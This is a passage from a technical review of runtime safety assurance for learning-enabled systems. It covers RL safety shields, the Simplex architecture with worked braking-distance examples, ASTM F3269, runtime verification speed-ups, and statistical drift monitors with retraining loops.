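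Kwon and colleagues' method requires much less from the designer. It is meant for robots whose mass, friction or other physical parameters vary between episodes. A neural network trained on 1,000 recorded episodes provides a set of typical movements, and during operation the software fits a weighted sum of these to the robot's observed motion. The software uses this sum to predict the robot's next position for each candidate action. Adaptive conformal prediction, a variant that adjusts to changing conditions, provides an error margin Γ. If safety depends on the distance to an obstacle and Γ is 3 centimetres, the predicted gap must exceed 6 centimetres, because the robot and the obstacle may each be up to 3 centimetres from their predicted positions.

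If no candidate passes, the robot takes the one with the best score. The theorem therefore bounds only the average rate of violations, by δ + e·(1 − δ), where e accounts for steps without a safe candidate. With the paper's setting of δ = 2%, the bound allows an average of at most 20 violations per 1,000 steps if a safe action is always available, and 69 if one is missing 5% of the time. The shield also predicts only one step ahead. In the grid, it would permit the flight from 3B to 4B because 4B is free of buildings. The shield relies on the training objective to discourage such moves.

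Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks, such as reaching a goal among obstacles, and included conditions outside the training range. The shield, combined with a training objective that favours safe actions, led to fewer violations than established constrained learners, though it did not eliminate them, and rewards remained competitive. The other learners had an advantage in this comparison because they had access to the hidden parameters. Running time increased by at most 14%.

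### Learning the shield from accidents

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents ADVICE, a shield that needs no model of the environment. ADVICE first lets the agent run unprotected for 1,000 episodes. It labels an action as unsafe if the agent crashed immediately afterwards, and as safe if it reached the goal or was the first of an episode. A neural network learns to place safe and unsafe examples far apart. For each new action, ADVICE finds the five nearest examples and permits the action if at least four of them are safe. Otherwise it searches for an alternative that passes the same test. If there is none, it allows the original action.

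The required number of safe neighbours varies between three and five. It rises if the crash rate over the last three episodes is more than one standard deviation above the rate over the last 25, and falls if it is more than one standard deviation below. Under the published formula, the number can fall only if more than half of the last 25 episodes ended in a crash, so the shield never becomes more permissive for an agent that is doing reasonably well.

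Bethell and colleagues prove that ADVICE misclassifies an action with probability at most exp(−g²/(2σ²)), where g is the gap between the safe and unsafe examples and σ is the noise in their placement. If g is three times σ, the bound is 1.1%, or about 11 misclassified actions in an episode of 1,000 steps. The proof assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the gap also holds in new situations. The second assumption is most of what a safety argument would have to establish.

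In simulated driving tasks with obstacles, ADVICE cut violations by about half compared with other methods for unknown environments, counting only the episodes after the shield came on. The agent still crashed, which may be partly due to how ADVICE labels moves. In the grid, the decisive mistake can come one or two moves before the collision, but ADVICE would mark only the last move as unsafe. A shield trained in one environment also cut violations by more than half in a similar one, so engineers could run the first 1,000 episodes in a simulator. The shield would then depend on how well the simulator matches reality.

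*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) infers a finite-state model from the agent's experience and computes the shield from that model. This also reduced undesired exploration significantly. However, no method that learns its model from experience can rule out a first accident, because an agent that has to choose between two untried actions may choose the unsafe one if nothing distinguishes them.

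### Does the shield need the very model that is missing?

Engineers use reinforcement learning because they lack a good model of the system, but proving a shield correct requires one. For this reason, Fiorino regards shields as unsuitable for learning without a model. If the model were complete, a planner could compute a good policy from it directly, with little need for learning.

Könighofer and colleagues reply that the shield needs only the parts of the model that affect safety. A drone's model might combine 36 cells, 36 possible destinations and ten temperature levels, giving 12,960 states. The destination and temperature don't affect whether the drone hits a building, so the shield can work with just 36 states. The agent learns everything else, including how to deliver packages quickly. Current shields can handle billions of states, but realistic environments may need more even after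 this reduction.

How much a shield needs to know about the system depends on the property it enforces. To make sure that every door sensor in DeltaIoT has a route to the gateway, a shield needs a list of links and the share of traffic on each, but not the noise, the energy use or the amount of traffic. If any one link may fail, the shield can require two separate routes without knowing how likely a failure is. The agent can then explore the remaining options to find the one that uses the least energy.

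A 10% limit on packet loss is different because it depends on the noise on each link, which the agent was supposed to learn. The shield would have to start with cautious bounds and tighten them, as Feng and colleagues do. That works only if the system can gather information safely before it knows much. Their robot could walk along the river with its lamp on until it saw the bridge, and when they switched off the part that learns from observations, the robot never learned to cross. DeltaIoT could send copies of its temperature readings over an untested link and keep door sensor data on links it has already measured.

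## What happens when a decision is wrong or late?

A shield corrects a learner one action at a time. The Simplex architecture keeps a complete second controller ready to take over. It has three parts:

- The main controller is normally in charge. It can be a neural network, a genetic algorithm or anything else that nobody has verified.
- The fallback controller is simpler and performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
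- The decision module checks the system at regular intervals and switches to the fallback while recovery is still possible.

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and later applied it to deep learning and reinforcement learning.

The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and the F-16 went into a dive. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS can't fly a mission, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems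 with Foundation Models* points out that the two controllers need not offer the same functions.

### The invariant and its proof

The decision module, like a shield, has to act before an accident becomes unavoidable. It must keep the system in recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep it safe.

At every check, the module asks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from any state that the system can reach before the next chance to switch. If so, the main controller stays in charge. The proof that this rule works is a short induction:

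1. The system starts in a state that passes the test.
2. After a passed test, the main controller can do whatever the hardware allows until the next check, because every state within its reach is recoverable.
3. If the next test also passes, step 2 applies again. If it fails, the fallback takes over. The previous test already allowed for the time this takes, so the system is still in a recoverable state, and the fallback keeps it safe.

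The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, only on limits to what it can do between checks, such as a maximum acceleration.

### When a car has to brake

Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards an obstacle at speed v and may accelerate at up to a. The fallback brakes at b, and up to τ seconds can pass between one check and the moment the brakes could respond to the next. The car then needs a distance of

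d = vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the last is its braking distance. At 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², a = 2 m/s² and τ = 0.3 s, the car travels 6.09 metres and reaches 20.6 m/s before braking. It needs another 42.44 metres to stop, so control must pass to the fallback about 48.5 metres from the obstacle.

| Delay τ | Distance at which control must pass |
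| --- | --- |
| 0 s | 40.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 42.8 m |
| 0.3 s | 48.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 54.4 m |
| 1 s | 69.4 m |
| 2 s | 101.6 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds almost three metres, so a slower decision module has to intervene earlier. It is still safe if the designer knows the delay.

An unexpected delay can cause a collision. Suppose the 0.3 seconds consist of 0.1 seconds between checks and 0.2 seconds for the switch and the brakes. If a car passes the test at 48.6 metres and the computer then skips one check, the car needs 51.4 metres to stop and can hit the obstacle at 5.3 m/s (19 km/h). *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the safety argument holds only if the decision module and the fallback run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can invalidate the argument.

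The trusted braking rate matters just as much. If the road is icy and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², a car that switches at 48.5 metres can still hit the obstacle at 33 km/h.

### Switching too early and switching back

Designers guard against such errors with margins, but wide margins make the fallback intervene when it isn't needed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable region by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time step. For a car with a top speed of 40 m/s, the spare stopping distance can shrink by up to 56 metres per second, so a 0.3-second time step gives a margin of 16.8 metres. If the designer uses this margin at every speed, a car at 20 m/s has to switch to the fallback at 56.8 metres instead of 48.5.

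False alarms can make a system less safe if people respond by turning it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably get the system turned off. Researchers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided to count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it started more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

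The decision module can wait longer before switching if it has more information about the current situation. On a dry road where the car can brake at 8 m/s², the switching distance falls to 32.6 metres. The module can also wait longer if it has several fallbacks, since it needs to act only when the last one is about to become impossible. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two ideas by computing safe regions for several candidate controllers in the current context. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) has the learned and safety components cooperate on perception. It also cites Neural Simplex, an earlier design in which the safe controller passes information to the main controller to reduce unnecessary takeovers.

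After a takeover, the module has to decide when to return control. The proof still holds if it does so as soon as the test passes again, but a main controller that keeps making the same mistake will soon trigger another takeover. Rapid switching wears out actuators and makes the ride uncomfortable. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish this unlatched design from a latched one, in which the fallback stays in control until a separate condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be both safe and stable before the main controller resumes control.

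### Main controllers that keep learning

The proof doesn't depend on the main controller's parameters, so the controller can keep learning in operation without a new proof. Trusted software or hardware outside the learner must then enforce the controller's acceleration limit, because training could otherwise remove it.

Even with a verified fallback, learning can change the overall risk, because the fallback depends on hardware that sometimes fails. Suppose the brakes fail in one of every 100,000 takeovers by the fallback. If the learner causes one takeover every 100 hours, the brakes fail on average once every 10 million hours. If the learner deteriorates and causes ten takeovers an hour, they fail once every 10,000 hours. Engineers should monitor the rate of takeovers and stop the learning if it rises.

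A system can satisfy the invariant without being useful, as a car that stopped in front of every obstacle would. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore adds a test of whether a command leaves the mission feasible, including whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints within the remaining budget.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The standards organisation ASTM International has turned this design into a standard for unmanned aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, covers "complex functions", which are functions that have not been through the accepted aviation assurance process. Its examples include machine learning and genetic algorithms. The designer must surround such a function with four trusted components: an input manager that checks the data, a safety monitor,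 a switch and at least one recovery function, which is the standard's term for a fallback. The designer must also

- define bounds that keep the aircraft safe, and a threshold at which the monitor activates a recovery function in time to stay within them,
- quantify all delays, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery,
- make sure that switching causes no harmful jolts,
- detect and handle failures of the trusted components, and
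- work out the system's coverage and use the system only within it.

Coverage is the set of operating conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can respond to it. If the monitor works at speeds from 20 to 90 m/s and the recovery function works from 35 to 120 m/s, the coverage is 35 to 90 m/s. Real systems have gaps in coverage. For instance, Auto GCAS must not start its manoeuvre when the aircraft is flying too slowly, and has to warn the pilot instead.

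The standard also recommends keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate and taking measures against frequent switching, but leaves the figures to the designer. It warns against using this architecture to make up for a badly designed main function.

*ASTM F3269*, a paper by working group members Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains that the trusted components need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. If an error in flight control could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet the strictest requirements. The standard keeps the requirements equally strict but applies them to components simple enough to meet them.

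In return, manufacturers can update the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a verified recovery function as its first fallback and the pilot as its second.

### Acting before the best plan is ready

The Simplex architecture can handle a late decision the same way as a wrong one, by letting the fallback act. In many self-adaptive systems, however, the fallback performs poorly and a good plan takes minutes to compute. Hybrid planning uses a quickly computed plan while a slower planner looks for a better one.

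In an invented example, a web service loses 10 euros a minute after a traffic surge. A simple rule cuts the loss to 4 euros a minute within five seconds. A full planner takes four minutes to find a configuration that cuts it to 1 euro a minute.

| Method | Loss in the first ten minutes |
| --- | --- |
| Simple rule only | €40.50 |
| Full planner only | €46.00 |
| Rule first, then full planner | €22.50 |

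The full planner should start from the state that the quick plan is expected to produce. If the rule starts two servers but the full planner works from the state before the surge, its plan may start servers that the service no longer needs. The managing system should also check the full planner's plan again before using it.

*Hybrid Planning with Receding Horizon* (2021) compares planning policies by the expected utility of their plans and by an estimate of how long each will take. The choice between policies can also be learned. In *When to Plan* (2026), an agent learned when to react immediately and when to plan, and reached its goals faster than agents that always reacted or always planned. To guarantee that the system will meet a deadline, the quick plan needs a proven limit on its running time, because neither an estimate nor a learned choice provides that guarantee.

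### Faster verification during operation

A managing system can also save time by making verification itself faster. Gerasimou (2016), in *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems*, tested three techniques on a simulated underwater vehicle that reconsiders its speed and sensor settings every five seconds:

- Caching stores recent results, so the model checker doesn't have to analyse the same situation twice.
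- Limited lookahead uses idle time to analyse situations close to the current one. The software compares sensor rates, divides each difference by the sensor's range, and analyses those situations whose largest difference is below a limit.
- Nearly optimal reconfiguration stops at the first valid configuration that is good enough. If past utilities ranged from 1.5 to 5.5 and the system demands 90% of that range, it accepts any valid configuration with a utility of at least 5.1.

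When the sensor rates fluctuated by at most 2% in normal operation, the vehicle needed 5.2–7.6% of the usual number of analyses. Response times fell to less than 17.5% of the original, except during an initial learning period for the third technique. The table shows the share of analyses still needed when the rates fluctuated by up to 10%.

| Stored results | Caching | Caching and lookahead | Caching and nearly optimal choice |
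| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 58.6% | 58.6% | 19–23% |
| 100,000 | 34.4% | 30.1% | 19–23% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.4% | 17.6% | 19–23% |

These figures exclude the analyses that lookahead runs in idle time, so lookahead reduces waiting time but not computation. The nearly optimal configurations met the requirements but cost 28% more on average than the best ones.

Engineers can also do most of the calculation before deployment by treating the uncertain quantities as parameters. In the small packet network from the first section, let x be the share of packets on the direct link, and let p, q and r be the loss rates of the direct link and the two relay links. The total loss is

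x·p + (1 − x)·(1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)).

With x = 40% and loss rates of 12%, 3% and 5%, the formula gives 9.51%, the same as the model checker. If r rises to 9%, the system only has to insert the new value to get 11.8%. The formula takes eight arithmetic operations, so a processor could evaluate it for 4,096 options in well under a millisecond. But formulas for large models can become extremely long, and engineers need a new one whenever the model's structure changes, for example when somebody adds a mote.

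### Proved limits and measured averages

Caching improves the average time but not the worst case. Suppose a new analysis takes ten seconds, retrieving a stored result takes 0.1 seconds, and the cache has the answer 95% of the time. The average is about 0.6 seconds, but a vehicle with five seconds to decide still misses one deadline in 20. The missed deadlines are likely to come when the decision matters most, because a sensor failure puts the vehicle in a situation it hasn't analysed before. Gerasimou notes that lookahead reverts to ordinary verification after a major change. A precomputed formula is more predictable because it takes the same number of operations every time.

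To prove a worst-case time, an engineer has to bound how long the slowest path through the program can take on a particular processor, including interruptions by other tasks. Measurements can't replace this proof. If 1,000 test runs all finish in time, at most 0.3% of runs under the same conditions will be late, with 95% confidence. At ten decisions a second, that still allows 108 late decisions an hour.

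A verified design can still miss its deadlines in practice. In *A Learning Approach to Enhance Assurances for Real-Time Self-Adaptive Systems*, Rodrigues, Caldas and colleagues (2018) designed a network of body sensors that warns of medical emergencies. They used the model checker UPPAAL to verify, among other things, that every component runs in each scheduling cycle and that the network detects an emergency within 250 milliseconds. They then built a prototype with a cycle of 100 milliseconds. With 20 sensor nodes, the average cycle took about 123 milliseconds. With ten or fewer, the averages were below 100, but some cycles still took longer. The prototype detected emergencies within 250 milliseconds, apart from some outliers.

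Rodrigues and colleagues trained decision trees on the prototype's logs to find which conditions caused delays. The results suggested, for example, running the slowest sensors last. The researchers also used learned patient profiles to adjust how often the sensors took readings, which made the battery last more than three times as long. They verified the changed design again in UPPAAL. Learning helped them find and correct timing problems, but it didn't prove a limit on the running time.

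In a Simplex architecture, only the decision module, the switch and the fallback need proven limits on their running time. In a 100-millisecond cycle, engineers could reserve 10 milliseconds for these components and give the main controller the rest. If the main controller doesn't answer in time, the decision module treats this as a failed check. With such a fallback, engineers could even use a language model that needs several minutes to write a plan, as long as it can't take processor time from the trusted components.

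### What if there is no safe fallback?

The argument depends on a fallback that can keep the system safe, but many systems have no obvious one. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, a hospital can't safely switch off a ventilator that a patient is using, and a car that stops in the middle of a motorway may cause an accident.

A system can also be in a safe state while moving. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aeroplane that circles in clear airspace and a spacecraft that drifts around another on a closed path without using its engines. The spacecraft can stay there for a long time, but the aeroplane will run out of fuel, so its fallback also has to include a landing.

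In other systems a safe state exists, but nobody can verify a controller that reaches it from everywhere. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead of proving the backup controller correct in advance. Before the system carries out a command from the main controller, an unverified backup controller proposes a plan for what to do next. A trusted monitor predicts where the plan leads. If the plan stays safe and ends in a known safe state, the system carries out the command and stores the plan. If not, or if the answer is late, the system follows its last stored plan. It therefore always has a checked plan available. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The method still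 needs an accurate model, a first plan and a safe state for each plan to end in.

Designers can also restrict the system to places where a fallback exists, as ASTM requires. A self-driving car that needs a hard shoulder to stop on can be limited to roads that have one. Designers can instead define safety more narrowly. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area. This may destroy the drone, but it protects people in populated areas nearby.

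None of this helps with a ventilator, which has to keep a patient breathing. Its fallback must do the same job as the learned controller, even if less well, for instance by returning to a fixed rate set by a doctor. DeltaIoT's failsafe setting is also this kind of fallback. Engineers still have to show that the fallback is good enough, and a low average packet loss doesn't prove that DeltaIoT's network stays within its limit in a storm. If no simple controller can do the job acceptably, the Simplex architecture can't provide a guarantee, and engineers have to verify the learning component itself or leave it out.

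## How does a system notice that a guarantee no longer applies?

A car with a verified fallback is safe only while its brakes slow it as quickly as the engineers assumed. On an icy road, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the car. Every guarantee described so far has similar conditions, and the managing system has to monitor the ones that can fail during operation.

### What can a system monitor?

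The simplest approach is to monitor the property itself. DeltaIoT's gateway can count missing packets and compare the loss with the 10% limit. This needs no model, but it detects a violation only after it has happened, which is too late for a drone that must never hit a building.

A system can instead monitor an assumption behind the guarantee. In the packet network from the first section, the calculated loss of 7.85% on the relay route is based on the assumption that the link from the relay to the gateway loses 5% of packets. If that link starts to lose 7%, the route loses 9.79%. The assumption is then false, but the route still meets the requirement, so the managing system has time to react.

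Many learned components have no such number to check. The evidence for them comes from test data, so the software uses out-of-distribution detection to check whether new inputs resemble that data. This check doesn't require the right answers, which makes it useful in operation, because a car has no record of the pedestrians its detector missed.

Some kinds of drift leave the inputs unchanged, however. Gheibi and Weyns distinguish three kinds:

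- Covariate drift changes the inputs, but the right answer for each input stays the same.
- Target drift changes the right answers. The same burst of network traffic can be an attack at one time and normal weekend use at another.
- Novel class appearance adds a kind of answer that did not exist during training, such as a new type of attack.

A check on the inputs can detect covariate drift but may miss target drift completely. It can also raise an alarm about unfamiliar inputs that the component handles well.

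### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Measurements fluctuate, so the managing system needs a statistical test to tell drift from chance. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. A system that tests each day's data separately therefore has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. If the system instead retests all the data so far after every new measurement, at a fixed significance level, it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

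An anytime-valid test has one limit for the whole run. The software keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each observation. The factor is never negative, and its average is at most 1 as long as the assumption holds. Ville's inequality then states that

Pr(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

This holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts with 1 euro and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 euros. Whatever rule the gambler uses to stop, the average final amount is at most 1 euro. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 euros, a chance above 5% would make that average more than 1 euro.

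Suppose a guarantee assumes that a web service fails on at most 1% of requests, and an engineer wants to detect a rise to about 3%. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the average factor is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1.

If the system raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even over a million requests. Three failures in a row raise the score from 1 to 27 and trigger the alarm at once, but scattered failures take longer to trigger it.

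| True failure rate | Average requests before the alarm | Average failures by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | at least 33 | at least 3 |
| 5% | at least 84 | at least 4 |
| 3% | at least 228 | at least 7 |
| 2% | at least 1,520 | at least 30 |

The score tends to shrink when the failure rate is below about 1.8%. So if the service failed on 1.5% of requests, which is 1.5 times the rate the guarantee allows, the alarm would probably never go off.

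A long good period also delays detection. After 1,000 requests at a failure rate of 1%, the score has typically fallen to about 0.0001. If the rate then rises to 3%, the alarm takes about 930 requests instead of 228. The software can avoid most of this delay by using a factor of 1 while recent data look normal, which keeps the score from falling. Ville's inequality still applies as long as the software chooses each factor before the next result arrives.

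### Monitoring a learned barrier certificate

In October 2026, Cao and colleagues applied this kind of test to barrier certificates, which are functions B of the system's state whose average value must never rise. At each step, their monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ · (B_new − B_old).

If the certificate is valid, the change in B averages at most zero, so the factor averages at most 1. The software sets λ based on earlier changes in B. It sets λ to zero when B has recently been falling and increases it when B keeps rising, up to a cap of 1/B_old that keeps the factor from becoming negative. The monitor needs only the observed states, not a model of the system.

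Cao and colleagues compared this adaptive monitor with a simple one that raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value. They simulated 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with a false-alarm limit of 5%.

| System | Certificate | Measure | Adaptive monitor | Simple monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-variable system | valid | highest false-alarm rate from any start | 0.9% | 4.8% |
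| Oscillator | valid | highest false-alarm rate from any start | 0% | 0% |
| Same oscillator, disturbed from step 100 | invalid | starts with alarms in over 5% of runs | 82.1% | 18.1% |
| Oscillator with a neural controller | invalid | starts with alarms in over 5% of runs | 79.0% | 24.0% |

Both monitors stayed within the limit, and the adaptive one detected the invalid certificates from far more starting states, but it was slow. For the neural controller, the score took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, so 100-step runs produced no alarms even though the certificate was invalid from the start. With a threshold that was stricter early in the run, stopping at the alarm reduced the share of runs that left the safe region from 42.9% to 22.7%.

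At that stricter threshold, 47% of the disturbed oscillator's runs triggered an alarm, although none left the safe region. The alarms correctly indicated that the certificate no longer applied, but stopping the system would not have prevented any accidents.

Cao and colleagues also ran a test on a simulated robot arm whose neural network turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push of 25 newtons. Because missing an exit from the workspace is serious, they lowered the alarm threshold early in the run. This raised the guaranteed limit on the chance of a false alarm in a run from 10% to about 27%, but none of the 30 fault-free runs triggered one. The arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without a monitor, and in 19 when the alarm stopped the arm. With a constant threshold, which keeps the limit at 10%, it left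 the workspace in 40 runs.

In one run with a wine bottle, the alarm came 2.6 seconds before the arm would have left the workspace. In some other runs, the arm left in less than two seconds, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. Stopping the arm also leaves its task unfinished, and only ten of the 180 faulty runs completed their task. After the software used a few recorded runs to correct the arm's commands, 101 runs completed their task, and the arm left the workspace in only one.

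The score restarts with each run, so the 5% limit on false alarms applies to each run separately, and a system could average five false alarms per 100 runs. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across 100 runs below 5% requires raising the threshold from 20 to 2,000. If the score grows by a constant factor at each step, detection then takes about 2.5 times as long.

### Re-estimating the runtime model

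An alarm shows that an assumption is probably false but doesn't provide a new value. For the probabilities in a runtime model, the managing system can calculate one by Bayesian updating, which combines an earlier estimate with new observations. Let p₀ be the earlier estimate and n₀ the number of observations it counts for. If an event then occurs x times in n new observations, the new estimate is

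p = (n₀ · p₀ + x) / (n₀ + n).

The choice of n₀ can determine whether the system detects a problem. In the earlier example, the loss on the link from the relay to the gateway rises from 5% to 9%, and the monitor counts 90 losses in 1,000 packets.

| Weight of the old estimate | New estimate for the link | Calculated loss on the relay route | Traffic splits accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 packets | 8.3% | 11.1% | none |
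| 10,000 packets | 5.4% | 8.2% | three of six |

No split actually meets the 10% limit any more, but with the heavier weight the model checker would still accept three. A long history has the same effect as a confident initial guess, so a link that has worked well for months will look good for too long after it deteriorates. The software can give old packets less weight, but its estimates then fluctuate more.

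The initial guess is also hard to obtain. An engineer may know how often a robot completes its mission but not the probability of each step in the model. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, published in August, present a method called EPIK that works backwards from the known results. In their example, a fruit-picking robot first positions itself, which succeeds 90% of the time. If a pick fails with probability x, the robot tries again with probability y. The probability of a successful mission is then

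0.9 · (1 − x) / (1 − 0.9 · x · y).

If 30% of picks fail, a mission success rate of 80% means the robot retries after 79% of failed picks. With these numbers, the model also predicts an average energy use of 2.76 units per mission, even if nobody has measured it.

The success rate alone can't determine both probabilities. If only 20% of picks fail and the robot retries after 56% of failures, it also succeeds in 80% of missions, but it uses 2.31 units of energy. EPIK therefore uses several results together, such as the success rate and the average mission time. A genetic algorithm searches for distributions of the unknown probabilities that best reproduce the experts' reports. In a controlled test with one unknown probability, the average predictions for time and energy were within 0.004 of the true values. That test used correct mission data, so it doesn't show how EPIK performs when experts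 misremember the past or conditions have changed.

EPIK runs before deployment. Its results are starting estimates for other software, which updates them with the formula above during operation.

### Detecting new conditions and retraining

A learned predictor that has gone out of date needs retraining, because updating a few probabilities is not enough. *Lifelong Self-Adaptation* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) introduces a second loop, above the managing system, that monitors for new conditions and retrains the predictor for them.

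The second loop runs every 20 adaptation cycles, or about every three hours in DeltaIoT. For each known condition, it keeps data and an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. The loop passes the latest measurements through each autoencoder and uses a statistical test to compare the output with that for the stored data. If the new measurements differ from every known condition, the loop trains another autoencoder and retrains the predictor on data from the new condition. If they match a known condition, it retrains the predictor on up to 1,000 of that condition's stored examples.

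Gheibi and Weyns simulated the 15-mote network for 1,500 cycles, or ten days, with two periods of extra interference like that from nearby construction work.

| Method | Median packet loss with drift |
| --- | --- |
| Always choosing the best option | 8.84% |
| Learning without the second loop | 19.56% |
| Second loop, one type of predictor | 11.53% |
| Second loop, choice of two predictors | 10.02% |

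Retraining every cycle on all the data collected so far worked about as well. But the training time kept growing, and after 6,500 cycles, or about six weeks, it would have exceeded the length of a cycle.

The loop detected 18 conditions. It tests at a fixed significance level of 2.5%, so about two of its 75 checks could be false alarms, or more if successive measurements are correlated. False alarms matter less here than for a robot that stops at each alarm, because they only cause unnecessary training.

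In another test, an array of 16 chemical sensors aged over three years while a classifier used their readings to identify gases. A classifier that never changed was right 35% of the time. One that retrained on the latest batch reached 77%, and adding the second loop raised this to 88%. The loop needed no labels to detect a new condition, but correcting the classifier required an operator to check the five least certain of 20 labels.

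Novel classes can also require a person to decide which outcomes are preferable. In Gheibi and Weyns's later study, the stakeholders in a 16-mote network rank groups of outcomes, such as "low loss, high energy use". After 250 cycles, interference moved most of the 1,296 options outside every known group. A fixed classifier then chose options with an average packet loss of 38.0%, compared with 17.7% for an ideal classifier given the new groups. The second loop can identify new groups but can't determine which ones people prefer, so it shows them to an operator to rank.

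Retraining may restore good decisions without restoring the original guarantee. Even the ideal classifier's average loss was well above the 10% limit used elsewhere for DeltaIoT. If no available option meets a limit, better predictions won't meet it either, and the operator has to change the network or the requirement.

### Deciding whether to trust a detector

*MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that decides during operation whether a learned component is reliable enough to use. The paper's example is a construction-site rover that recognises obstacles with a neural network trained mostly on images taken in clear weather. If such a vehicle drives into a dust cloud, retraining the network would take too long.

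Before deployment, engineers add simulated rain, dust and lens flare to test images and measure how much the detector's recall (the share of objects it finds) falls. They use the results to train a second neural network, called a behaviour oracle, which predicts from a camera image how much recall will fall.

| Predicted fall in recall | Category | Rover's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 5% | little impact | continue normally |
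| 5% to 10% | degraded | drive more slowly and keep farther from objects |
| More than 10% | compromised | stop |

The software combines this prediction with a goal model, a tree that breaks a requirement such as "navigate safely" into conditions on measured values. If the conditions don't hold, the software looks for a response that would restore them. Some conditions can be partly satisfied, with a score between 0 and 1. Tyre pressure scores 1 at its target of 221 kilopascals, and the score falls to 0 as the pressure moves 14 kilopascals away in either direction. In one scenario, tyre pressure scored 0.95 and friction 0.80. Because the lower score was above the threshold of 0.5, the software let the rover continue. Without this tolerance, small sensor errors would have triggered an unnecessary response.

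Langford and colleagues demonstrated MoDALAS in a few scenarios with a 1.1-metre rover, but pandemic restrictions prevented a full test at a construction site. The method gives no bound on how often its oracle is wrong. It covers only conditions that engineers can describe and simulate in advance, so an oracle trained on rain, dust and lens flare may classify a snowy image as harmless.

### Leaving the intended operating conditions

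A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it was designed for. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that recalculates the risk when a system leaves this domain.

In their maritime example, a situation consists of the density of two types of vessel nearby (none, low or high for each) and the time to the next possible collision (short or long). This gives 18 situations. Tests before deployment provide the probabilities of moving from one situation to another or to a failure. During operation, SAVE then repeats four steps:

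1. It updates the probabilities with new observations.
2. The PRISM model checker calculates the risk of failure from the current situation.
3. If the risk exceeds a limit, SAVE finds the situation that exceeds its limit by the most and blocks it. In the model, the ship then stays in that situation instead of continuing. In practice, it makes an emergency stop.
4. PRISM checks the changed model, and SAVE blocks further situations if necessary.

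Vázquez and colleagues tested 20 cases in which random disturbances broke at least one limit. SAVE met the limits again in 14 of them by blocking up to four situations. But the limits were extremely loose. The probability of a near-collision within 50 situations only had to be below 95%, and the probability of having too little time to react only had to be below 99%. The experiment shows that the procedure can run, but meeting such limits would not make a ship safe.

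The guarantee also assumes that stopping keeps the ship safe. In the model, a blocked situation cannot lead to failure, but a real ship needs time to stop, and another vessel can still hit it afterwards. SAVE also has to recognise the situation. It can update its probabilities when vessels are faster than expected, but its model does not cover objects that fit neither type of vessel.

### When harm comes before the alarm

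For rare failures, all of these methods need far too much data. Suppose a guarantee assumes one dangerous failure per million hours, and the true rate doubles. A running score designed to detect exactly this change, with a false-alarm limit of 5%, would take at least 7.8 million hours on average, and about 16 dangerous failures would have happened by then. Engineers therefore have to monitor something more frequent, such as the braking rate at every stop or the number of takeovers by the fallback.

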